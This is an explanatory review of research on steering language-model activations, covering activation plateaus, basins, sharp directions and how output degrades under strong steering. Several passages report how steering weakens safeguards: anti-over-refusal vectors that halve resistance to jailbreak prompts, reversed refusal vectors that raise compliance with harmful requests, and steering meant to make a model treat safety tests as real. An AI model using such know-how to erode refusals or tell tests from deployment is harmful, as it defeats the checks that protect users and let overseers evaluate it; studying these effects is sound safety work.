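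Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used this kind of distance to study the space between real activations. They recorded the last token's activations h_A and h_B for two prompts after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt with this activation replaced by

h_A + t(h_B − h_A),

for 50 values of t from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the output typically changed little at first, jumped around the middle and then changed little again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

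The tests covered OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion, using 1,000 pairs of ten-token passages from books. The jump was steeper in larger models and sharpened as training progressed. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to t. A smaller test at layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved similarly. Gemma was an exception, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

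Stable regions seem to reflect meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed abruptly on the path between "the street was very" and "the street was in", which are usually followed by different words. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish similar prompts more finely. Stable regions appear much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. A path between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of feed-forward units switched sign.

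### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. The plateaus vanished when the researchers fixed each block's output at its average over the path between two prompts. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper, so the jump at the boundary was sharpest when many layers lay between the edit and the measurement.

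These small corrections add up over several layers. For example, suppose each layer takes a point that is a fraction t of the way from one activation to another and moves it to 3t² − 2t³, which is closer to whichever activation is nearer. Over four layers, a point at 0.30 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005. A point at 0.45 ends at 0.26, and one at 0.55 ends at 0.74. Increasing the push from 0 to 0.30 therefore changes the result by only 0.005, while increasing it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the result by almost half the distance between the two activations.

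A version of GPT-2 Large with a linear step in place of LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus as the ordinary model. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so it may have kept behavior it learned with LayerNorm. Still, the result suggests that plateaus, which weaken the response to small pushes, are distinct from the dilution caused by normalization, which limits how much the effect of a large push grows as the push gets stronger.

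Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found similar structure in Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They moved activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measured where a block of layers stretched or compressed each circle. The layers compressed the circle around each real activation and stretched it between two of them, creating separate basins.

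Steering can move an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lie in separate basins along the refusal direction. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The English basin covers a much wider range of angles than the Chinese or Greek one, so the same rotation could move a Chinese text's activation out of its basin but leave an English text's activation inside.

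Differences like these may be one reason a steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis, found that steering was more reliable when a behavior's example pairs all differed in similar directions. It attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that a single direction approximates poorly.

### Do later layers treat features differently?

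One theory of plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that models represent more features than the residual stream has entries. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces faint false readings of many others. A network that computes with such features needs to correct these errors by suppressing faint readings while letting strong ones through. A random push spreads over thousands of features and may leave each reading too faint to matter, whereas a push along one feature should get past this suppression at a smaller size.

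Heimersheim and Mendel reported early support for this prediction, since pushes toward other real activations changed the output sooner than random pushes did. Heimersheim later lost confidence in the comparison because of baseline effects described in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024).

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided much of this problem by comparing directions with mixtures of the same directions. At layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, they rotated the last token's activation at constant length and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median over 30 five-token prompts and recorded the angle at which it passed a threshold. If the angles for two directions are θ₁ and θ₂, a mixture breaks out of the plateau when

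(x₁/sin θ₁)^p + (x₂/sin θ₂)^p = 1.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions, as fractions of the activation's length. The exponent p comes from fitting the formula to the measured angles.

If p is 2, a mixture of two directions breaks out as easily as either direction alone, after allowing for their different sensitivities. If p is larger, the mixture needs a stronger push. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the push must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which gives the last column of this table.

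| Type of direction | Median p | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages for contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE feature | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Direction optimized for a large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Difference between averages for random prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random direction | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Direction in which activations vary most | 1.97 | −0.5% |

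Directions likely to be features consistently had an exponent p above 2, and the result for contrasting prompts held in five other models. Rotating those directions toward random ones gradually lowered p to 2. An exponent above 2 makes little difference when a push is split between two features, but the difference grows as the push spreads over more of them. By the same formula, at p = 2.3, a push divided evenly among 1,000 features would have to be about 1.6 times as large as a push along one feature to have the same effect.

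The true effect may be stronger, because researchers can only approximate a model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the features' exact directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from general robustness rather than error correction. In a preliminary search, they found directions with a high p that didn't behave like features.

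### Activations assembled from features

An activation can contain plausible features at plausible strengths and still lack a normal plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues used an SAE to split real activations from GPT-2 small into features, then replaced each active feature with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. A more careful version also reproduced how closely each feature's direction aligned with the strongest feature's.

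Researchers pushed real activations toward different targets and recorded the distance at which the model's output changed fastest. The activations typically had a norm of about 56.

| Target | Average distance to the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic activation, careful version | 21.7 |
| Synthetic activation, simple version | 24.8 |
| Random point with realistic averages and correlations | 26.2 |

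The careful version nearly matched real activations as a target, partly because it was closer to the starting point than the simple version was. It did worse as a starting point, with a plateau about as weak as a random point's. The simple version's plateau was even weaker.

Finlayson and colleagues found a similar difference in larger models, using synthetic activations that matched the statistics of real ones but weren't built from SAE features. Two real activations usually had a barrier between them, while two synthetic ones tended to share a basin. The barrier was higher for a random real pair than for a random synthetic pair in 94% to 99.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Later layers gradually moved synthetic activations toward regions where real ones occur.

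Steering creates unusual combinations of features in much the same way. A steered activation may therefore become more sensitive to further changes even while every feature is still within its training range.

### Removing a feature and doubling it

Removing a feature with activation a pushes the model's internal state by −ad, where d is the feature's direction. Doubling the feature pushes it equally far the other way, by +ad. Jack Lindsey compared the two in a four-layer transformer, in an experiment published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Lindsey trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer, multiplied active features by 0 or 2, and measured how much the model's loss increased. According to Giglemiani and colleagues' account, removing a feature had a significantly larger effect than doubling it, and dampening a feature had almost as strong an effect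 as removing it.

Removing a feature may have a larger effect than doubling it because removal deletes information the prediction depends on, while doubling only exaggerates information already there. Error correction could also explain this asymmetry, because a dampened feature could fall below the level at which later layers respond to it. The geometry of normalization can't explain much of the difference. If a feature has an activation of 8 and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it and has length 100, removing the feature turns the stream by 4.6 degrees and doubling it turns the stream by 4.5 degrees.

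The result suggests that lowering an active feature usually has a larger effect than raising it by the same amount, and that the response to raising it may start to saturate near its normal values. But the evidence is limited. Anthropic presented the experiment as preliminary, the edit was followed by only one layer, and doubling a feature is far less extreme than clamping it at ten times its maximum. The experiment also didn't test lowering features that are absent from the text, which steering often targets. Lowering those features pushes them below zero, where SAE feature activations never go.

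### Sharp and flat directions

A single steering vector can combine parts with very different effects. To separate them, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, define a behavioral loss L(v). It is the average of −log p over a set of prompts, where p is the probability that the steered model begins its answer with a word typical of the intended behavior, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. If the steering vector v changes by a small vector u, the loss becomes approximately

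L(v + u) ≈ L(v) + g · u + ½uᵀHu.

The vector g gives the slope of the loss, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Azizi and colleagues call H the steering Hessian. When u points along an eigenvector of H, the last term is ½λs², where s is the length of u and λ is the curvature in that direction. Sharp directions have a large positive or negative λ, and flat directions have a λ close to zero.

Azizi and colleagues estimated H at three layers each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, 36 conditions in all. The condition number, the largest |λ| divided by the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727. At 50, a change along the sharpest direction has 50 times the second-order effect of an equally long change along the flattest. These numbers depend on how long the search for eigenvectors runs, and it ran for only 40 steps in a space of 3,584 or 4,096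 dimensions. In one condition, the number rose from 766 with 20 steps to 1,488 with 80, because a longer search finds flatter directions.

The standard steering vector, a difference between averages, had only 1–5% of its squared length in the 15 sharpest directions. Azizi and colleagues isolated this part, scaled it up to the length of the whole vector and steered with it. In each of the 36 conditions, the model favored the opposite of the intended behavior in 53% to 100% of tests.

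This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. A part with 1–5% of the squared length has 10–22% of the length, so the stretching made it roughly 4.5 to 10 times as strong as in the original vector. Random directions also produced reversal rates of 60–86% in most conditions. The paper defines its measure as the probability of the intended word minus that of its opposite, with no correction for the unsteered model, so a push with no effect would count as a reversal wherever the opposite word was already more likely.

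Removing the sharp part of the vector provides better evidence. The vector kept at least 97% of its length and barely changed direction, but it produced better text than the original in all 25 conditions tested. The original vector was meant to strengthen refusal, but it lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. Without its sharp part, the vector raised the rate to 88–98%. Reversing the original vector gave a rate of 68% at a layer where removing the sharp part gave 98%.

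Some gains were smaller. When Azizi and colleagues repeated the sycophancy tests with 200 answers per condition, honesty scores rose by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing too many directions can weaken the benefit. For sycophancy in Llama, removing five worked best, and removing 25 worked less well. Removal also makes harmful steering more effective. When the researchers used the refusal vectors in reverse, Qwen fully or partly complied with 80% of harmful requests after removal, compared with 68% before.

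### From a small push to a large one

Azizi and colleagues derived limits on the effect of removal from the curvature at α = 1, but their text-generation tests used α = 3 and α = 5, so the improvements in those tests are empirical results that the limits don't cover. They argue that the relative sharpness of directions doesn't depend on α, because H is proportional to α². But H also depends on how the later layers respond at h + αv, and this point moves as α grows. If the point crosses from a plateau into a boundary, the slope and the curvature can both change greatly.

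When the response has plateaus, predictions from small pushes can be too low or too high. Suppose the output has moved 1% of the way to its final value at r = 0.1, 3% at r = 0.3, 50% at r = 0.5 and 98% at r = 1. A straight line from zero through the first measurement predicts 5% at r = 0.5, a tenth of the true value. A line through the measurements at r = 0.3 and r = 0.5 predicts about 168% at r = 1. Measuring curvature at r = 0.1 wouldn't help much, because the response there shows little sign of the later jump.

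This is consistent with the near-linear log-odds and S-shaped probabilities seen in steering experiments. Those experiments often steer at middle layers, which leaves fewer layers to sharpen the boundaries. They also usually average over many prompts, which smooths out jumps that occur at different strengths. It is therefore hard to predict from a smooth average how much more steering a particular prompt can take.

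Linear predictions can still work well for comparing directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicted the effects of 14 directions from how closely each lined up with a difference between averages and the strength at which each reached a fixed level of side effects. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of model and concept, but they were consistently too low in Gemma. The method needs measured side-effect curves, so it can rank directions at a tested level of side effects but can't predict where an untested vector will fail.

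The direction of a push affects the output differently at extreme magnitudes. Finlayson and colleagues used circular paths partly because straight ones led to very long activations, to which some models' layers added only a nearly constant vector. This is consistent with the limit LN(v)Wᵀ for a steered transformer, which doesn't include the later layers. The slope and curvature near α = 0 depend heavily on those layers, so they don't determine which words dominate in the limit.

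## What goes wrong in the text when steering is too strong?

As steering gets stronger, a model's answers usually drift from the question toward the steered concept, then contain more factual errors, and finally repeat a few words endlessly. The strength at which this happens varies widely when measured in multiples of a feature's maximum. Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote fluent text with a feature at ten times its maximum, while a small Llama model sometimes produced gibberish at little more than twice the maximum.

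### Claude 3 Sonnet's clamped features

In the best-known demonstrations, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped single features of Claude 3 Sonnet at every token and compared the results with the model's normal output.

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it normally would not |
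| Addition | 5 | Read code that multiplies 1 by 2, gave the result as 3 and explained that the code adds |
| Code error | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | Ignored a misspelled variable and gave the result of the corrected code |

With a slightly different prompt, clamping the code error feature at −5 made the model rewrite the code without the mistake, but this result depended on the prompt's exact wording.

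All these values lie outside the training range, yet the effects fit what the features respond to in ordinary text. An SAE never gives a feature a negative activation, but the effect at −5 was the opposite of the effect at 3, so in this case the pattern continued both above and below the training range. These are selected examples and don't show how often such edits fail.

Anthropic then put a version of the model with a stronger bridge feature online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Relevance suffers first in these replies, which are still fluent and still respond to the request.

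Setting a feature to around 100 times its observed maximum, in either direction, typically made Claude 3 Sonnet produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues mostly used values between −10 and 10 times that maximum, and the value they needed differed from feature to feature. Interesting effects usually required values beyond any observed in their sample.

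Some directions had no useful range of strengths. Templeton and colleagues built steering vectors from a handful of example texts for seven concepts that they had steered successfully with SAE features. They adjusted the strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsensical and raising it when nothing changed. For five of the seven concepts, they found no strength in between that worked. Vectors built from more examples might have done better.

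### Why ten times the maximum may be a moderate push

Expressing steering strength as a multiple of a feature's maximum can make the disturbance sound larger than it is. Templeton and colleagues don't report how the bridge feature's maximum compares in length with a typical activation. If it were 5% of that length, clamping the feature at ten times its maximum would give a relative strength of r = 0.5, and the original content would keep 89% of its usual strength after normalization. At 100 times the maximum, r would be 5 and the original content would keep a fifth of its strength, which fits the nonsense the model produced at that level.

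The recorded maximum is also too low. SAE training penalizes large feature activations to keep most features inactive, and as a side effect SAEs systematically underestimate the active ones. If a feature's true peak is 10 and the SAE records 8, ten times the recorded maximum is only eight times the true one.

Related features add to the discrepancy. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such large values because they changed one feature at a time, whereas ordinary text activates several features with similar meanings together. The directions of these features often overlap. Suppose that when a feature reaches its maximum of 8, four related features are also at 8, each with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the first. The activation then extends 8 + 4 × 0.4 × 8 = 20.8 along the first feature's direction. Clamping that feature at 80 on unrelated text sets it to ten times its own maximum,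 but to less than four times the extent that occurs naturally.

### A narrow window in a small Llama model

An attempt to repeat the bridge demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how much the unit used to measure steering strength matters. It used an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15, whose recorded maximum was 4.77. A typical activation at that layer has a length of about 15, so the feature's maximum is nearly a third of that length. Steering at ten times the maximum would be a relative strength of 3.2, or 3.2 times the length of a typical activation, and the model broke down at a much lower strength.

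| Steering strength α | Multiple of the maximum | Relative strength r | "Who are you?" | Request for business ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.53 | The model claims to be a large metal structure | No clear effect |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |
| Above 20 | Above 4.2 | Above 1.3 | Almost always gibberish | Almost always gibberish |

Neither 8 nor 11 worked for both prompts. A wider sweep used 50 prompts and a judge model that scored each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. At low strengths, the model behaved as if nobody had steered it. When the added vector reached about half the length of the activation, mentions of the tower increased and the other two scores dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the mentions disappeared too, and the output consisted of strings such as "E E E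 E".

Even the best steering strength was a poor compromise. On 400 prompts, the average scores were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Each answer's combined score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. The combined score averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model with a written instruction to mention the tower.

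The harmonic mean of the three averages is 1.0. The much lower figure of 0.44 implies that the good scores often came from different answers. Some mentioned the tower in broken text, and others were fluent but left it out. A steering strength can therefore seem acceptable on every measure when scores are averaged, but work in relatively few individual answers.

Dilution through normalization can't fully explain the gibberish, because at r = 0.73 the original content keeps 81% of its usual strength when a steering vector perpendicular to it is added. Crossing the edge of an activation plateau is a more likely trigger, since it can change the output suddenly. Feedback probably makes the problem worse, because each token the model generates becomes part of its input, so one accidental repetition makes the next more likely. Sampling less randomly and penalizing tokens already used together reduced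 repetition and improved fluency without changing how often the model mentioned the tower.

The experiment also included steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, but this helped only marginally. It should have helped considerably if large values were necessary mainly because related features were missing. However, the eight features may have been near-duplicates, in which case the test provides little evidence about features that complement one another.

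### Invented facts, then repetition

The Eiffel Tower scores measure fluency and obedience but not accuracy. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested accuracy by steering models as they wrote summaries, which a reader can check against the source. The study used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and texts ranging from chat messages to scientific papers. The steering vectors were differences between average activations, computed for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic. Steering strengths ranged from −5 to 5.

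Text quality fell substantially in every model once the steering strength passed 2 in either direction. Braun and colleagues report that the model first invents facts that suit the steered property, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with it.

The smallest Llama model, steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, summarized an article about criticism of the airline Finnair for its statements about flying over Ukraine after the loss of flight MH17. The model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". It also contradicted itself, writing both that the airline had continued to fly in Ukrainian airspace and that it had decided not to. The summary's sentences are mostly grammatical, so a fluency score could miss these errors.

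To measure how common such errors are, Braun and colleagues counted contradictions between summary and source in 25 summaries per setting.

| Model | Property | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Steering for sentiment caused more errors than steering for readability, presumably because making a summary of bad news cheerful requires changing its content, not just its wording. The samples were small, at 25 each. The larger model made fewer errors in total, but its count tripled or quadrupled, while the smaller model's count a little more than doubled.

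The second stage is easiest to see with toxicity, a property that safety training suppresses. Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no increase in toxicity until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then its text was already deteriorating. Llama 3.2 1B repeated a single swear word when steered far enough toward toxicity, and produced little but the word "and" when steered far enough away from it. This fits the prompt-independent limit, where the words that dominate under strong negative steering need not be opposites of the concept.

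Safety training didn't remove Llama 3.2 3B's ability to write toxic text. When Braun and colleagues added a prompt that asked for toxic language, the model produced it at moderate steering strengths without collapsing. Prompts also helped steer harmless properties. Gemma 3 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift its average sentiment noticeably, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same sentiment. Combining prompts with steering also increased the damage at any given strength, so its advantage comes from needing less steering.

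### When stronger steering undoes its own effect

Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each steering strength from 0 to 1. It rated the language as simpler under positive steering and more complex under negative steering.

| Steering strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
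| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Steering at 0.5 achieves the whole gain in simplicity with almost no damage to the text. Increasing the strength to 1.5 makes the text no simpler and cuts fluency by 30 percentage points. Here simplicity stops improving before the damage becomes serious, so raising the strength past that point only makes the text worse.

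At a strength of 5, the effect reverses. Although the vector points toward simplicity, the judge rates the text as less simple than the unsteered summaries, 0.53 compared with 0.80. A separate readability classifier also gives it a lower score than the unsteered text, −0.8 compared with −0.6, even though a strength of 2 raised the score to 0.2. This is probably because incoherent text is hard to read even when its words are short.

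Such a reversal can happen without the concept's direction changing its meaning inside the model. Mentions of the Eiffel Tower also fell at high strengths because the model no longer produced words. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores for topical focus rose up to a strength of 2, then fell at 5 as the text deteriorated. Persona answers that collapse to chance are another example. Each of these measures needs a usable answer, which the model stops giving under strong steering. A reversal in otherwise coherent text would be stronger evidence that a direction means something else at high magnitudes.

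The two stages, invented facts and then broken language, also overlap. Between steering strengths of 1 and 2, fluency drops by about half but faithfulness by only a quarter. When the steered property is stylistic, such as readability, language can break down before many facts change. Invented facts come first mainly when the steered property conflicts with the source.

### Wrong answers to exam questions

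Steering can make a model less accurate even on questions unrelated to the steered behavior. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects from algebra to law. It combined each question with 14 requests, such as to be funny, concise or empathetic.

Sprejer and colleagues steered the model with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It turns a written request into examples with and without the behavior, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features. The team compared this with putting the request in the prompt, using a judge model to score behavior from 0 to 5 and coherence from 1 to 5.

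| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
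| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Accuracy varied widely with the requested style, which the averages don't show. Steering the 8B model to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive left accuracy at about 61%. These styles suit exam answers, so the model needed little change. Steering it to be humorous or emotional cut accuracy to about 33%, and steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing among four options.

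Part of this loss may come from unfinished answers rather than faulty reasoning, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a marked final answer. They also found that less coherent responses were less often correct, but the correlation was only about 0.3 in each model. Coherence therefore explains only about 9% of the variation in correctness, and a steered model can give a coherent answer that is wrong.

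Auto Steer set the strengths automatically, so the study measures the loss of ability at one tool's settings and can't show how that loss grows with strength. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that feature steering faces a fundamental trade-off between behavior and ability. Testing a range of strengths might still show that half the strength keeps most of the behavior with a small fraction of the loss, as it did for readability in summaries.

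### Damage that general benchmarks miss

Researchers who tune the strength carefully tend to find much smaller losses on benchmarks, but related behavior can still suffer. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to correct over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each method and model, they chose the strength, between 0.5 and 4, that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones.

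These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with a difference between averages:

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful | 84% | 92% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 55% | 48% |
| Correct answers to math word problems | 45% | 50% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt | 55% | 27% |

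The changes on MMLU and the math problems were not statistically significant. A researcher who checked only general ability and ordinary harmful requests would probably have approved this setting. But safe responses fell by half when Goyal and Daumé began each harmful request with one of 25 jailbreak prompts, which disguise the request to get past a model's safeguards. Resistance to jailbreaks dropped by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and steering method, even though these methods included measures to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

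Goyal and Daumé attribute the drop to two shifts in the activations that add up. A jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request's activation toward those of harmless requests, and steering against over-refusal pushes it in much the same direction.

The S-shaped response to steering explains why the damage stays hidden without a jailbreak. In log-odds, the fall from 55% to 27% is a shift of about −1.2. The same shift would take safe responses to ordinary harmful requests from 97% to 91%, close to the measured 93%. So a push that does great damage when the model is near the tipping point can look harmless when the model refuses firmly. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma 2 2B, where steering with the same method raised safe responses to ordinary harmful requests from 92% to 96% but lowered resistance to jailbreaks from 60% to 44%.

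Side effects can also be one-way. When Braun and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B's summaries toward toxicity, the sentiment became more negative, but steering toward negative sentiment didn't make the summaries more toxic. Most other pairs of properties barely affected each other until the text broke down. According to Sprejer and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude 3 Sonnet against social bias had unpredictable effects outside the target and made the text less coherent at extreme strengths.

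### Some behaviors tolerate less steering than others

The damage also depends on what a model needs to know to show a behavior. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored how well each answer expressed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
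| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but has trouble supplying knowledge. An impression of Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, and a single direction added to every token can't select the right fact for each question. Across all behaviors, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers.

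The ranking of behaviors isn't settled, because two parts of the study rank them differently. In the sweep of steering coefficients, stock characters and matters of style reached higher peak scores than personality traits and harmful tendencies. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits ranked first. The choice of coefficient could explain the difference, since using a single coefficient gives higher scores to behaviors that peak near it.

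Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. For a vegan persona, their main example, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher ones. They attribute this to the greater stability of larger samples. But the average difference between positive and negative examples also shrank as the datasets grew. If this made the vectors shorter, the same coefficient gave a weaker push, which would explain some of the extra tolerance.

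### Do larger models break before they can be steered?

Larger models generally keep their text and accuracy intact at steering strengths that damage smaller ones, but this resistance could also make them harder to steer. A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the range of useful strengths will disappear as models become more capable. Weak steering would fail because the model would recover from it, and strong steering would destroy the model's abilities before producing the intended change. The post is mainly about steering that makes a model treat a safety test as real.

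Its evidence is a small experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models. The author built a steering vector from the difference between activations for "owl" and "hawk", then asked the models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). At each steering strength, the author measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model solved. Smaller models called the caracara an owl at strengths where they could still write code, but the largest ones became incoherent before they ever did so. Among the three smaller models, the range of strengths that produced a wrong answer without incoherence also shrank with model size on two further questions, about a capital city and a planet.

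The design compares two effects of the same push within each model, so differences in activation length between models, a common source of error, can't create the trend. But it covers only three questions, and five coding problems give a very coarse measure of ability. The owl vector also contains nothing that lowers the probability of "falcon", so it may be a poor tool for this question. In the discussion below the post, the author allows that inexperience with steering may have contributed to the result, and says making a model state a specific false fact may be unusually difficult.

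Tests on other behaviors gave the opposite result. Braun and colleagues found that larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, responded more strongly to steering and lost less quality. They suggest that additional layers help a model absorb the disturbance. In the Auto Steer experiment, the behavior score rose nearly as much in the 70B model (0.48) as in the 8B model (0.56). The 70B model lost 12 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 18 for the 8B model, and less than half as much coherence. However, steering the 70B model to be motivational still damaged it severely, cutting its accuracy to 36.3%.

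Wu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 support neither trend, since the apparent effect of model size disappeared once they matched relative strength.

The type of behavior being steered probably explains much of the disagreement. A model asked for a cheerful or humorous tone can usually choose among many suitable words without contradicting anything it knows, but to give a false answer it has to override its knowledge. The forum post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, so a vector added at one point leaves other routes to the correct answer intact. If so, the same redundancy would protect a larger model's text from degrading under steering and make its factual answers harder to change. The Gemma result would then apply to well-known facts rather than to steering in general. It may not apply to a model's belief that it is being tested,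 which is an uncertain inference and could be easier to shift.

A model can treat an odd statement in its own answer as a mistake and correct it, even while the steering continues. This recovery could raise the minimum strength at which steering works. The post cites it in Llama 3.3 70B, and a reader in the discussion recalls that Golden Gate Claude often tried to change the subject and sometimes briefly succeeded. Tests that score only a single word or a multiple-choice answer can't detect recovery because they end before it can happen.

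## Can steering stay within the familiar range and still work?

Later layers work most reliably on activations like those from training, so researchers have looked for ways to steer while keeping activations within the familiar range. Their methods keep some property of the activation normal, such as its length or the value of the steered feature. For similar control, some of these methods damage the text or the model's abilities less than plain steering does, but none gives full control without any damage.

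### Changing direction but not length

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation, while rotational methods change only the direction. Part of the argument for these methods is the finding that classifiers can recognize concepts from direction alone, but this doesn't show that keeping the length fixed preserves the quality of the generated text.

To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva split each activation into two parts:

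h = ‖h‖ · (c d + √(1 − c²) e).

Here d is the steering direction, c is the cosine of the angle between h and d, and e is the direction of everything else in h. Both d and e have length 1. A rotation replaces c with a target t:

h becomes ‖h‖ · (t d + √(1 − t²) e).

Adding a multiple of d reaches the same target if the researcher calculates α separately for each token. The result points in exactly the same direction but is longer, because addition leaves the original content at full length while rotation shrinks it. These are the values for an activation that starts perpendicular to d:

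| Target t | Relative strength r of the matching addition | Total length after addition | Length of original content after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

At high steering targets, rotating a model's activations, which keeps their length fixed, did more harm than the matching addition, which lets the length grow. Rotation raised perplexity much more and reduced MMLU accuracy more. The tests covered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steered for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

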